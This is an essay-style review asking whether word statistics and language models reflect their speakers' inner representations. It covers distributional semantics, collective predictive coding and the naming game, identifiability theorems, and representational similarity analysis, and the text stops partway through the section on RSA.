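# Does a shared language reflect the inner representations of its speakers, and how is representational alignment measured?

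## Word statistics, internal representations and the question between them

Computer models that take in only text arrange words much as people do when they judge similarity of meaning. The human judgments are usually ratings. In SimLex-999, for example, people rated word pairs from 0 to 10, giving *vanish* and *disappear* 9.8, *muscle* and *bone* 3.65, and *hole* and *agreement* 0.3 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). A text model scores each pair based on which words occur near which others, and these scores tend to rise and fall with the human ones. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in their review *Distributional Semantics*, consider this robust correlation perhaps the field's biggest success.

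One explanation of the match is that people mentally organise concepts such as cherries and computers, and this organisation guides what they say. A large body of text (a corpus) collects what very many people have said, so a model that extracts its regularities would recover what the speakers' minds have in common. But two sets of scores can agree for other reasons, so the match alone does not establish this causal explanation.

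### The distributional hypothesis

Distributional semantics describes a word's meaning by the contexts in which people use it. The approach goes back to linguists of the 1950s. In a 1954 passage that Lenci and Sahlgren quote in *Distributional Semantics*, the American linguist Zellig Harris compared *oculist* with *eye-doctor* and with *lawyer*. He treated *oculist* and *eye-doctor* as synonyms because they occur in almost identical contexts. *Oculist* and *lawyer* share only some of their contexts, and Harris took their difference in meaning to correspond "roughly to the amount of difference in their environments". Three years later, J. R. Firth wrote in Britain, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." The idea that words with similar linguistic contexts have similar meanings is now called the distributional hypothesis.

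Textbooks cite Harris and Firth together, but they disagreed about what a context is. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) shows from a close reading that Harris wanted to describe language as a pattern of forms, without help from psychology. Firth started from the whole situation of speaking, including the objects and people present. Models that learn from text alone use context in Harris's sense, even when their makers quote Firth, because the only context they have is other words.

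Harris also assumed that the linguist is describing one homogeneous dialect, and thought that in most cases this "presents no problem". William Labov, a pioneer of sociolinguistics, objected that most New Yorkers were not consistent even with themselves, let alone with each other. His objection also applies to inferring speakers' inner representations from a corpus, because a corpus mixes the usage of many people. Experiments are needed to establish whether those people share one structure that a model could find.

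In *The distributional hypothesis*, Sahlgren (2008) describes the hypothesis as "a strong methodological claim with a weak semantic foundation". It holds that differences in meaning go with differences in distribution, but it does not specify which contexts to count or which kind of meaning they convey. Simple models cannot tell synonyms from antonyms, for instance, because people use *hot* and *cold* in much the same sentences. Harris himself gave a counterexample, "bumped into a pole", which can mean having a small accident or meeting a person from Poland.

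### From counts to a word embedding

Suppose a reader meets the unfamiliar word *ongchoi* in a sentence about sautéing it with garlic, then in another about serving it over rice, and has seen *spinach* and *chard* in sentences like these. The reader will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. Jurafsky and Martin use this example to motivate a mechanical version of the guess. Go through a corpus, and at every occurrence of a word note which other words stand within, say, four places to the left or right. Their counts from Wikipedia for four words and three neighbours look like this:

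| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1683 | 1670 |
| information | 5 | 3982 | 3325 |

Each row is already a crude word embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word. The numbers are computed from a body of text so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. A full table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 words, and most of its cells are zero.

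To compare two rows, one can multiply them column by column and add up the results, which gives the dot product. For *cherry* and *information* that is 442×5 + 8×3982 + 2×3325 = 40,716. For *cherry* and *strawberry* it is 442×60 = 26,520. By this measure a cherry is more like information than like a strawberry, which is absurd, and the reason is simply that *information* is a common word with big counts. The usual remedy is to divide by the lengths of the two vectors, where the length |v| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

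cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It depends on the proportions in which each word occurs with its neighbours, not on how frequent the word is. Because counts are never negative, it runs from 0 (no shared neighbours) to 1 (the same proportions). The row for *cherry* has length 442.1 and the row for *information* 5187.7, so their cosine is 40,716 / (442.1 × 5187.7), or about .018. *Digital* and *information* have a cosine of .996, and *cherry* and *strawberry* have one above .999.

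A word's nearest neighbours depend on the size of the window. One study found that with two words on either side, the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts* were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale; with five, they were *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*. Sahlgren distinguishes words that occur together, such as *coffee* and *cup*, from words that can take each other's place in a sentence, such as *hungry* and *thirsty*. People rating pairs for SimLex-999 had to keep similarity apart from mere relatedness, and Contreras Kallens and Christiansen report that the models that preceded large language models did much worse on it than on looser tests. A claim that a model matches human judgment is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the humans were asked to judge.

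Most embeddings in use are shorter than a row of counts, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers, and are learned through prediction. The best-known method, word2vec, starts with random vectors and uses them to predict whether the word *c* is likely to appear near the word *w*. It computes the probability as 1/(1 + e^(−c·w)), which rises with the dot product of the two words' vectors. Wherever *apricot* appears next to *jam* in the corpus, the algorithm adjusts their vectors to increase the dot product. It also draws a few words at random, such as *aardvark*, and adjusts the vectors to lower their dot products with *apricot*. After training on enough text, the engineer keeps only the vectors. Word2vec is closely related mathematically to a reweighted table of counts, so its vectors still summarize which words appear near each other.

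Large language models extend the same idea. They are networks of many layers that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, for every word it processes. Word2vec assigns *ape* one fixed vector, but a language model's activations for the word differ between a sentence about an ape eating a banana and one about a fighter who "went ape". To get a single vector for the word, researchers have to combine activations across layers or sentences, and the resulting vectors have generally outperformed the older kinds.

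### Internal representations and the relations between them

An internal representation is a state of a brain or a network that stands for an item and guides what the system does with it. In a person, it is whatever makes the word *cherry* bring a small red fruit to mind and leads the person to group it with *strawberry* when sorting a list. In a language model, the activations for *cherry* play the corresponding role, at least to the extent that they affect the model's later predictions.

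Researchers can measure such states only indirectly. They can ask people for judgments, but a judgment also depends on how the person understood the question. Recordings of brain activity are more direct, but they consist of physical signals, and researchers have to infer what the activity represents. Although anyone with access to a network can copy its activations exactly, the activations come without labels, and different combinations of layers give vectors with different properties.

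Ratings, embeddings and brain recordings are also hard to compare directly. A person's rating is a number out of ten, an embedding may be 300 decimals, and a brain recording is a pattern over many points of tissue, so the entries in one don't correspond to the entries in another. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman offered a way around this in 1970. They argued that a representation need not resemble its object ("the internal representation for a square need not itself be square"), but that the representation of a square should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called this correspondence between the relations among things and the relations among their representations a second-order isomorphism.

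The same reasoning applies to two representing systems. Shuffling the columns of the table of counts above changes the order of the numbers in at least three of the four rows, so those rows no longer match the originals entry by entry, but every cosine stays the same. The four words form six pairs, and the six cosines make up the model's similarity structure, which is the full set of similarities between all pairs of items in one person, brain or model. With 100 words there would be 4,950 pairs. Two systems can code every item differently and still have the same similarity structure. The degree to which they do, by a stated measure, is their representational alignment. For example, they might agree only on each item's nearest neighbour, or they might agree on the order of all the distances. One common measure, representational similarity analysis, correlates the two sets of pairwise values.

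Two systems can also share relations between words without sharing the words' content. The row for *cherry* relates the word to other words without supplying the fruit's colour or taste. A list of neighbours for *cat* leads to *kitten* and *feline* and back to *cat*, but never to an actual cat. Critics of distributional semantics have made this point for decades. It is a fair objection to the idea that word vectors are all there is to meaning, but not to the match in similarity structure, which can be real even if one system has encountered cats and the other hasn't.

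### Three claims about the match

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others. The group claim is that word statistics match a group's average judgments. The individual claim is that they match the judgments of particular people. The causal claim is that speakers' internal representations produce the match by shaping the word usage that the statistics are drawn from.

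Word statistics can match a group's average ratings better than they match the ratings of any one member, as an invented example shows. Ann rates *cherry*–*strawberry* 9 for similarity, *digital*–*information* 5 and *cherry*–*digital* 1. Ben gives the same pairs 5, 9 and 1. Their average is 7, 7 and 1, which differs from both sets of ratings. The cosines from the Wikipedia counts are close to 1 for the fruits and for the computing words, and close to 0 for the mixed pair, so they correlate almost perfectly with the average. (A correlation of 1 means that two lists of numbers rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no such relation.) The correlation with either Ann's or Ben's ratings alone is only about .87.

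How much this matters depends on how much people differ. Sahlgren cites several studies, from 1965 onwards, in which people who rated word pairs agreed closely. But a list that runs from near-synonyms to unrelated pairs is easy to put in order, so agreement on it is weak evidence that two people would agree on finer comparisons. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen expect people to differ a good deal, since what a word calls up in someone depends on that person's memories and bodily experience. They think distributional models capture a community's shared patterns of word use and are not models of individual minds. If they are right, the group claim could hold while the individual claim held only loosely.

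The causal claim requires a direction of causation as well as a match between word statistics and internal representations. *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* (Lenci, 2008) distinguishes a weak version of the distributional hypothesis from a strong one. In the weak version, meaning, whatever its nature, is a hidden variable behind how people distribute words, and analysts infer it from the correlation. In the strong version, the distributions also have a causal role, because people form mental representations of words by repeatedly encountering them in context. The causal claim above runs the other way, from representation to usage. Its most explicit form is collective predictive coding, the hypothesis that a language forms as a community's joint inference from its members' internal representations.

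This explanation has two main rivals. The first is that a shared world may shape both minds and texts. For example, cherries and strawberries go into pies, so cooks know it and recipes mention it. Shepard (2001), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, proposed something similar for perception and thought in general, suggesting that minds may reflect the principles of the universe in which they evolved. The second is that language may shape minds, as in Lenci's strong version, so that people judge words alike because they have heard them used alike. Zettersten, Suffill and Lupyan, in *Nameability affects subjective and objective measures of visual similarity*, found that the verbal labels people attach to shapes predict how similar the shapes look to them. That fits the second rival, but the prediction alone doesn't show that the labels cause the similarity, since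 shapes that already look alike tend to attract the same names.

These explanations can all be true at once. The shared-world explanation is compatible with representations playing a part, since even a writer of recipes has to think about a recipe before writing it down. The dispute is over whether representations add any structure of their own, or whether any creature that kept track of the same facts would have produced the same word statistics. A correlation between cosine similarities between words and ratings of fruit cannot settle this. Better evidence would come from cases where speakers group things in ways that the things themselves do not determine, or from experiments that change the words while keeping the things the same.

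## The argument that a language pools its speakers' representations

Tadahiro Taniguchi, who studies how people and robots come to share symbols, has developed the causal claim furthest, working with several groups of collaborators in Japan. They start from predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its internal representations when a prediction fails. In *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022) suggested that communities do something similar. Under this collective predictive coding hypothesis, each member observes only part of the world, and the language they build together is a joint guess at what lies behind everyone's observations.

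### The model

In its simplest form, which Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues (2024) give in *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence*, the hypothesis consists of two formulas. The first is a generative model, which describes how observations would arise if one started from the language:

p(w, z_1, …, z_K, o_1, …, o_K) = p(w) × ∏_k p(o_k | z_k) p(z_k | w)

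There are K agents, who may be people or robots. The shared language, such as a word or a sentence, is w, the internal representation of agent k is z_k, and what agent k observes is o_k. The bar means "given". The probability of the word before anyone observes anything is p(w), and p(z_k | w) is the probability that agent k is in a certain internal state given that word. Hearing *cherry* makes some states more likely than others. The state in turn leads the agent to expect certain observations, such as a glimpse of something small and red, with probability p(o_k | z_k). The sign ∏_k means multiplying these terms over all the agents.

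Each agent in the model has its own p(z_k | w), so Ann and Ben can attach somewhat different inner states to the same word. But only w links these states, so once the word is known, Ann's state gives no further information about Ben's.

The second formula runs the other way, from observations to language:

q(w, z_1, …, z_K | o_1, …, o_K) = q(w | z_1, …, z_K) × ∏_k q(z_k | o_k)

The letter q marks these as estimates. Each agent first works out a representation from its own observations, and the group then works out the language from everyone's representations. Taniguchi and colleagues call this second step upward organization. Downward constraint is the reverse influence, in which an existing language shapes how its speakers represent things. It corresponds to p(z_k | w) in the first formula.

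Earlier papers assumed that one shared variable links the agents. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, derive this link from the fact that two people can look at the same thing. In an invented example, a bowl holds equal numbers of cherries and lemons, and Ann and Ben each register the kind of fruit correctly nine times out of ten. If they look at separate fruits picked at random, the chance that both register a cherry is .5 × .5 = .25. If they look at the same fruit, the chance is .5 × .9 × .9 + .5 × .1 × .1 = .41. Looking at the same fruit makes their private states depend on each other, although neither can inspect the other's mind. This dependence comes entirely from the kind of fruit, so a word for the kind could capture it.

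The derivation assumes that the world divides into categories, and it ignores any agreement about differences within a category. If some cherries are darker than others, Ann and Ben may both notice, but the word *cherry* doesn't indicate the difference. The private observations also don't determine a unique set of categories.

The mathematics is also very general. Hashimoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *Atom as an Agent*, applied it to simulated magnets. They treated each atom as an agent that observes only the direction of its own spin, and the shared variable that emerged closely matched the magnetization, the quantity physicists use to describe the whole magnet. They describe the method as standard latent-variable modelling and say that the "theoretical heart" of collective predictive coding is the assumed structure, in which everything is linked through w. But if the same equations work for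 magnets, writing them down for a community of speakers is not evidence that the speakers behave this way, and the evidence has to come from what people do when they talk.

### The naming game

Computing q(w | z_1, …, z_K) directly requires access to everyone's representations at once. The Metropolis–Hastings naming game, named after a standard algorithm for sampling from a probability distribution, avoids this. Two agents play it as follows.

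1. Both look at the same object, each from its own viewpoint, and each forms a representation.
2. The speaker proposes a sign, choosing at random according to how probable each sign is given the speaker's own representation.
3. The listener compares the proposed sign with the one it currently uses for the object, and accepts the proposal with probability r = min(1, P(z_listener | proposed sign) / P(z_listener | current sign)).
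4. After they have gone through all the objects, the listener updates its perceptual categories and its understanding of the signs.
5. They swap roles and start again.

Suppose Ben, the listener, currently calls a small dark fruit a plum. The fit between a word and his representation of the fruit is the probability that he would have this representation if the word were the right one. The fit is 0.6 for *cherry* and 0.2 for *plum*. If Ann proposes *cherry*, the ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, which the rule caps at 1, so Ben always accepts. But if he already calls the fruit a cherry and Ann proposes *plum*, the ratio is 0.2/0.6, so he switches one time in three.

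Ben sometimes adopts the word that fits worse for him because Ann's choice of word is evidence about what she perceives, and the rule gives that evidence the right weight. Suppose Ann's fits are 0.3 for *cherry* and 0.6 for *plum*, Ben's are 0.6 and 0.2, and the two words are equally probable beforehand. *Plum* then has a probability of two-thirds on Ann's evidence alone, and *cherry* has a probability of three-quarters on Ben's alone. An observer who knew both sets of fits would multiply them, getting 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for *cherry* and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for *plum*, which makes *cherry* 60% probable.

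The game produces the same figure without the observer. While Ben uses *cherry*, he changes to *plum* with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 per round. While he uses *plum*, he changes to *cherry* with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 per round. The two changes are equally frequent when he uses *cherry* 60% of the time, since .6 × 2/9 = .4 × 1/3.

Taniguchi and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in general, the game draws samples from the joint distribution of the signs, both agents' representations and both agents' learned knowledge, given everything the two have observed. The proof works because the speaker's terms cancel out of the acceptance ratio, which leaves a quantity the listener can compute alone.

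The result assumes that both agents attend to the same object, that the speaker samples signs from its own beliefs, that the listener applies the rule exactly, and that both update their knowledge by Bayesian inference. It doesn't require any reward or correction. In simulations, networks that played the game sorted images nearly as well as a method with access to both agents' representations. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) extends the two-agent result to larger groups as an approximation, and *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (Nomura, Aoki and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to agents that must coordinate their movements.

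However, this theorem does not by itself explain word statistics, because it concerns only which sign goes with which object. The 2022 simulations used ten bare labels and no sentences, so they had no distributional semantics. Two agents can agree perfectly about which fruits are cherries, plums and lemons while the labels contain no information about whether a cherry is more like a plum than like a lemon. Later versions of the game use word sequences and captions, but proving that agents sample signs correctly does not prove that co-occurrence counts reproduce the distances in any speaker's internal representations.

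### Whether people follow the rule

Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, tried the game on 20 people in ten pairs. The partners sat in separate rooms. Each of them first sorted 15 colour patches into categories labelled A to E. They then took turns proposing a letter as the name of a patch, which the partner accepted or rejected. From each person's categories the researchers estimated the acceptance probability r that the rule called for, and they fitted a straight line to what people really did:

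actual acceptance = 0.51 × r + 0.48

Someone who followed the rule exactly would have a slope of 1 and a constant of 0. Participants accepted nearly always when the rule called for acceptance, but they also accepted about half the time when it called for almost certain rejection. On the easier of two sets of colours, seven of the 20 participants accepted practically everything. The rule still predicted decisions better overall than four alternatives, including a constant acceptance rate, though for six participants it was not significantly better than a constant rate.

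Okumura and colleagues take the result as support for collective predictive coding. It does show that people weigh a proposed name against their own categories, but they depart from the rule enough to matter. If the fitted line is applied to the dark fruit example, the listener uses *cherry* 43% of the time when Ann always proposes and 69% when Ben does, whereas the exact rule gives 60% either way. A community that accepted names this readily would still settle on words, but the words would partly reflect who talks most. The two partners also saw identical patches, so they had little private evidence to pool.

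### From speakers to language models

In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to large language models. They treat every sentence in a corpus as a sample from the distribution that a community has inferred from everything its members have seen and done. On this view, society is an encoder that turns representations into text, and a language model is the matching decoder. The model forms its own activations, z_LM, when it processes a sentence, so the full chain runs from the speakers' representations to text to z_LM.

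Taniguchi and colleagues call this the collective world model hypothesis. A language model has no sight or touch, yet it seems to contain a good deal of knowledge about the world. The hypothesis is that it acquired this knowledge by approximating a model of the world that human society had already built and written down. This would explain why word vectors can solve analogies, as when the vector for *London* minus *UK* plus *France* lands near *Paris*. They think it would also explain why models trained on text and models trained on images might converge on similar structures, as the Platonic representation hypothesis proposes.

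Text is the only channel between the speakers' minds and the model. The central step in the argument is that a model that captures the distribution of the text must therefore develop a space whose relational structure "necessarily mirrors" that of the speakers' representations. The model is supposed to recover the geometry of the speakers' z_k, though it does not recover their particular values.

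Elsewhere, the same paper concedes that it is an open question whether real conversation carries out this kind of inference, and that direct empirical evidence for the hypothesis "remains limited". In a short commentary, *Beyond Individuals*, Taniguchi (2025) calls the view that language is a collectively formed representation "a hypothetical idea". The two 2026 papers by Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa extend the theory and try it out on simulated agents and magnets. They don't make the most important comparison for testing the hypothesis, which is between the representations of real speakers and those of a model trained on those speakers' text.

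The caution about "necessarily" is warranted. If a model learns only from text, it can get the speakers' structure only from that text. But the text may not carry all of the structure, and more than one structure could have produced the same text.

### Text as a lossy code

People can use the same words even if their inner representations have different geometries. Suppose Ann represents red, orange and yellow as evenly spaced points on a line, in that order, while Ben represents them as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Red is then twice as far from yellow as from orange for Ann, but equally far from both for Ben. If they draw the boundaries between the colours in the same places, they will use the same colour word for any given object, and a reader could not tell from a record of those words which of them had chosen them.

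People do more than name things. Ann might write that orange lies between red and yellow, while Ben might never say so. The more kinds of sentence a corpus contains, the fewer geometries are compatible with it. This is the best reply that defenders of the pooling account can give. The question is then how much of the speakers' structure ordinary writing determines.

Taniguchi and colleagues themselves raised related cases in 2024. Two people could use colour words identically even if one's colour experiences were inverted relative to the other's. The two could also have swapped the meanings of two words without noticing. The researchers conclude that structural equivalence in language does not guarantee structural equivalence in experience. Inverted colours are a weaker objection here than they seem, since a perfect inversion would preserve all the similarities between colours. The line and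 the triangle are a harder case because the similarities themselves differ.

### Nearly the same predictions from different representations

The second half of the chain, from text to z_LM, has a related problem, and here there are theorems. Identifiability theory asks how far a system's outputs determine what is inside it. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a family of models that includes language models of the usual kind. Such a model turns a context x into a vector f(x), and it has a vector g(y) for each possible next word y. It computes the probability of y from the dot product of the two:

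p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ_y' exp(f(x) · g(y'))

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A known result about this family lends some support to the pooling account. If two models assign exactly the same probabilities in every context, and their vectors spread over all the available dimensions, then an invertible linear transformation converts the context vectors of one into those of the other. Such a transformation is a combination of rotating, stretching and shearing that can be reversed.

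Even this allows similarities to change. For example, two contexts with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every context vector by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every word vector by 3, the dot products between contexts and words stay the same, and so do the predictions. But the two context vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of .8. Identical outputs therefore guarantee the same structure only if a stretched representation counts as equivalent to the original.

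Real models never assign exactly the same probabilities, so Nielsen and colleagues asked what happens when two models' probabilities are nearly the same. The usual measure of this closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the first. Language models minimize a closely related quantity in training. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily close to zero while their representations are far from linearly related.

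This is because unlikely outcomes barely affect the KL divergence. Suppose one model, shown a picture, gives *truck* a probability of .9998, *ship* .00019 and *horse* .00001, and a second model swaps the last two figures. The first model rates *ship* 19 times as likely as *horse*, and the second does the reverse. A similarity structure consists of this kind of information, but the KL divergence between the models is only about .0005. In their proof, Nielsen and colleagues take a model whose representations form clusters, rearrange the clusters to make a second model, and then lengthen the word vectors so that both models give the right answer a probability ever closer to 1. In one run, the KL divergence fell from .89 to .0001, while a score of linear relatedness, which is 1 for a perfect relation and 0 for none, stayed near .001.

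They also found a similar result in trained networks. Two image classifiers that differed only in their training run had almost the same loss on test images (1.19 and 1.18). In one, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other it lay between cars and horses. This example is weaker than the theorem because the KL divergence between the two networks was 1.13, which is not small, and the networks had to fit ten classes into two dimensions.

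Nielsen and colleagues also proved a result that supports the pooling account. They defined a stricter distance, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities after rescaling them, so that disagreements about unlikely outcomes count. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. In a small artificial task, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. But the dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so with 1,000 dimensions the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 1/2,000. The image classifiers were too far apart for it to apply.

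A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), found a simpler distance that works, the typical difference between two models' raw scores before they become probabilities. A small KL divergence keeps this distance small if no outcome has a probability near zero, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it allows the squared distance to be more than 20 million times the KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues saw the effect when they trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher". Students trained to minimize KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions and still lose features that were readable from the teacher's representations, such as visible attributes of the pictured object. Students trained to match the raw scores kept more of these features.

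These results apply to minds only by analogy. The theorems compare only the last layers of two models from the same mathematical family, with the same number of dimensions. A society of speakers is not such a model, and nobody knows the probability that a speaker's mind assigns to a sentence the speaker never utters. The negative theorem also proves only that dissimilar models with nearly the same outputs exist, not that training usually finds them, and the result for wider networks suggests that large models may tend to agree. So the theorem refutes the claim that language models necessarily mirror speakers, but leaves open whether they actually do. If they do, the explanation has to include something about how networks learn, or about the breadth of what people write, in addition to the bottleneck.

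### What people leave unsaid

Reporting bias, a mismatch between text and the world, also weakens the first half of the chain. It arises because people speak to inform each other, so they tend to leave out what the listener already knows. *Yellow banana* is a less likely phrase than *green banana*, according to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), although most people would picture a banana as yellow.

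Nobody needs to mention the representations that everybody shares, so a simple count of what people say would under-represent the common core and over-represent the exceptions. This is a problem for a theory of pooling. Taniguchi and colleagues treat a sentence as a sample from what the community has inferred about the world, but speakers also choose sentences because they are worth saying. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the framework does not fully cover the pragmatic side of language.

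The missing facts matter less if a learner can reconstruct them from other facts. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, which deals with models that learn from captioned images, colours are a mild case. The word *black* alone occurs in 3.2% of the captions in LAION, a large collection of captioned images, and black shoes are similar in colour to a black horse, so a model can learn the colour and the object separately and combine them. Relations in time are much harder. The scene "before a game" looks nothing like the scene "before an exam", and captions seldom mention such things, so a model has few examples and can't easily apply what it learns from one to the next. A model that has only text lacks the pictures too, so it has to infer the banana's colour from indirect evidence, such as comparisons that use a banana to explain the colour of something else.

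### What the rival explanations predict

The rival shared-world explanation is partly built into the theory. In the derivation from joint attention, the fruit couples Ann's state to Ben's. The speakers contribute only their recognition, meaning the probabilities that a given object produces a given internal state (nine in ten in the bowl example). If everyone's recognition simply copied the facts, the structure of the text would come from the world, and the speakers would add nothing to it.

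The pooling account therefore makes a distinct prediction only where people's recognition departs from the facts in a way they share. Violet and red light lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people see them as fairly similar. Colour words in text should therefore form roughly a circle if text follows the speakers, or a line if it follows the physics. A defender of the shared-world view could reply that human eyes are part of the world too, but that concedes that the structure passed through the speakers. A cleaner test, if it were possible, would compare two communities that live in the same place and write about the same things but have different eyes. Pooling predicts that their word statistics would differ. The shared-world view predicts that they wouldn't, and also that a camera or a measuring instrument would recover whatever structure the text contains.

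The other rival view is that language shapes minds. If so, children's judgments should grow more like the word statistics as they learn the language, and speakers of different languages should differ in the same direction as their texts. Under upward organization, much of the structure should be there before the words. Taniguchi and colleagues cite evidence for both views. Winawer and colleagues found in 2007 that speakers of Russian, which has separate basic words for light and dark blue, were faster than English speakers at telling the two apart. In support of upward organization, infants perceive colours in categories before they can speak, and in 2025 Moriguchi and colleagues found no substantial differences in how children and adults in Japan and China judge the similarity of colours.

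Taniguchi and colleagues include both directions of influence in their model and decline to say which dominates. This is probably realistic, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any structure that precedes words counts as upward organization and any that follows them counts as downward constraint. To be testable, the theory would have to predict how strong each influence is in a given domain, which it doesn't yet do.

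Another explanation concerns only the link from text to model. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the shapes found inside word embeddings and language models to regularities in how often pairs of words occur together. Suppose that the number of times two months appear together fell smoothly with the number of months between them. A model that compresses those counts would arrange the twelve names in a circle. The paper reports that such shapes survive substantial changes to the counts, and attributes this to many other words carrying the same information. By this account, text from a random generator with the same statistics would produce the same circle. The pooling account is compatible with this, since it seeks to explain why people's writing has those statistics. But it means that a circle of months inside a language model is evidence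 about the text, and a separate argument is needed to draw conclusions about the people who wrote it.

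## How two representations are compared

If a language pools its speakers' representations, a model trained on their text should have roughly the same similarity structure as the speakers. Testing this means comparing a person with a model, although no part of one corresponds to any particular part of the other. Comparing two people raises the same difficulty. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, expects the fine pattern of nerve-cell activity in a brain region to be as individual as a fingerprint, even if the region does the same job in everyone. Researchers therefore can't compare two people's brains by matching their cells one by one.

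### Fodor and Lepore's objection

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that the activations of a neural network form a space in which nearby points have similar meanings. A space for faces might have one axis for nose width and others for other features. Each face would be a point, and faces that look alike would lie close together.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that Churchland's account explains similarity only within one person's mind. It says two concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space, so Ann's concept can resemble Ben's only if their spaces have the same axes. But whether an axis in Ann's mind means the same as an axis in Ben's is also a question about sameness of meaning. Fodor and Lepore call this "just the old semantic identity problem back again" (quoted in Laakso and Cottrell, 1998, *How Can I Know What You Think?*).

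Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, illustrate the difficulty of comparing concepts using two people's concepts of Nebraska. One believes Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's semantic space therefore has an axis, nearness to Guadalajara, that the second person's lacks. People can also give the same axis different weights. One person may think philosophers have to be well read and engineers don't, while another thinks the reverse. Fodor and Lepore see no principle for turning such differences into a degree of similarity, which leaves it unclear how many differences two concepts can have and still be similar.

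### Distances instead of positions

Laakso and Cottrell replied that the axes don't have to match. They measure the distance between every pair of items within each system, then correlate the two lists of distances. This gives a numerical measure of Shepard and Chipman's second-order isomorphism. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a space doesn't change its distances, and scaling it uniformly doesn't change the correlation. The two spaces can also have different numbers of axes.

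Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave different networks the samples in different codes, which they liken to different species having different senses. One code gave the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths as numbers between 0 and 1. Another gave the same intensities as 96 binary digits, and a third spread each intensity over five overlapping detectors. The last contained only the digits of the sample's serial number, which carried some information about colour because the samples came sorted by colour.

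Five networks learned from each code. Each network had three hidden units, whose activations served as its internal representation. The distances between these activations correlated above .87 for networks that used the same code. The correlations were still above .8 between networks that used different light-based codes, while networks that used serial numbers resembled the others somewhat less. A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. The number made little difference among the rest, since the average correlation between networks with the same code was .93.

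This is weaker evidence of agreement between "species" than it seems, because the codes based on light were similar to begin with. Distances among the raw inputs correlated at nearly 1 between the first code and the detector code, and at about .6 between the binary code and either of those. The serial numbers were a better test because, as inputs, they were almost uncorrelated with the other codes. In the second experiment, the networks that used them correlated at only about .3 with those that used light intensities. Laakso and Cottrell think the most likely reason is that these networks had less training.

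All the networks also learned the same five labels. Learning a label draws together the samples that share it and separates them from the others, regardless of the code. The experiment is therefore better evidence that shared categories can make representations alike than that independent learners would arrive at the same structure. It fits the view that language shapes minds at least as well as it fits pooling.

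Churchland called the work "a decisive answer" to the objection, but Fodor and Lepore disagreed. They pointed out that the axes of a network's activation space are neurons, not properties such as nearness to Guadalajara. Someone who finds matching patterns of activity in two brains still needs an argument that the patterns have matching contents. They also doubted that similarity of meaning could replace sameness of meaning in a theory of language. For example, being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false while Nixon is in a coma.

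The correlation of distances is still a reasonable measure of structure despite both replies, but the first reply limits what a high correlation can show. A small example below quantifies this limit.

### Representational similarity analysis

Ten years after Laakso and Cottrell's conference paper, *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed correlating dissimilarity matrices to connect three branches of neuroscience: brain-activity recording, behavioural studies and computer modelling. Researchers usually call the procedure RSA, and Nili, Wingfield and colleagues published free software for it in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014).

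The researcher first chooses a set of items, such as words or pictures. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 92 images in Nili and colleagues' demonstration give 4,186. The researcher then presents every item to both systems and records the responses. In a brain scan, the response is a pattern of activity over many small blocks of tissue called voxels. In a language model, it is a list of activations. People can also report directly how different two items seem.

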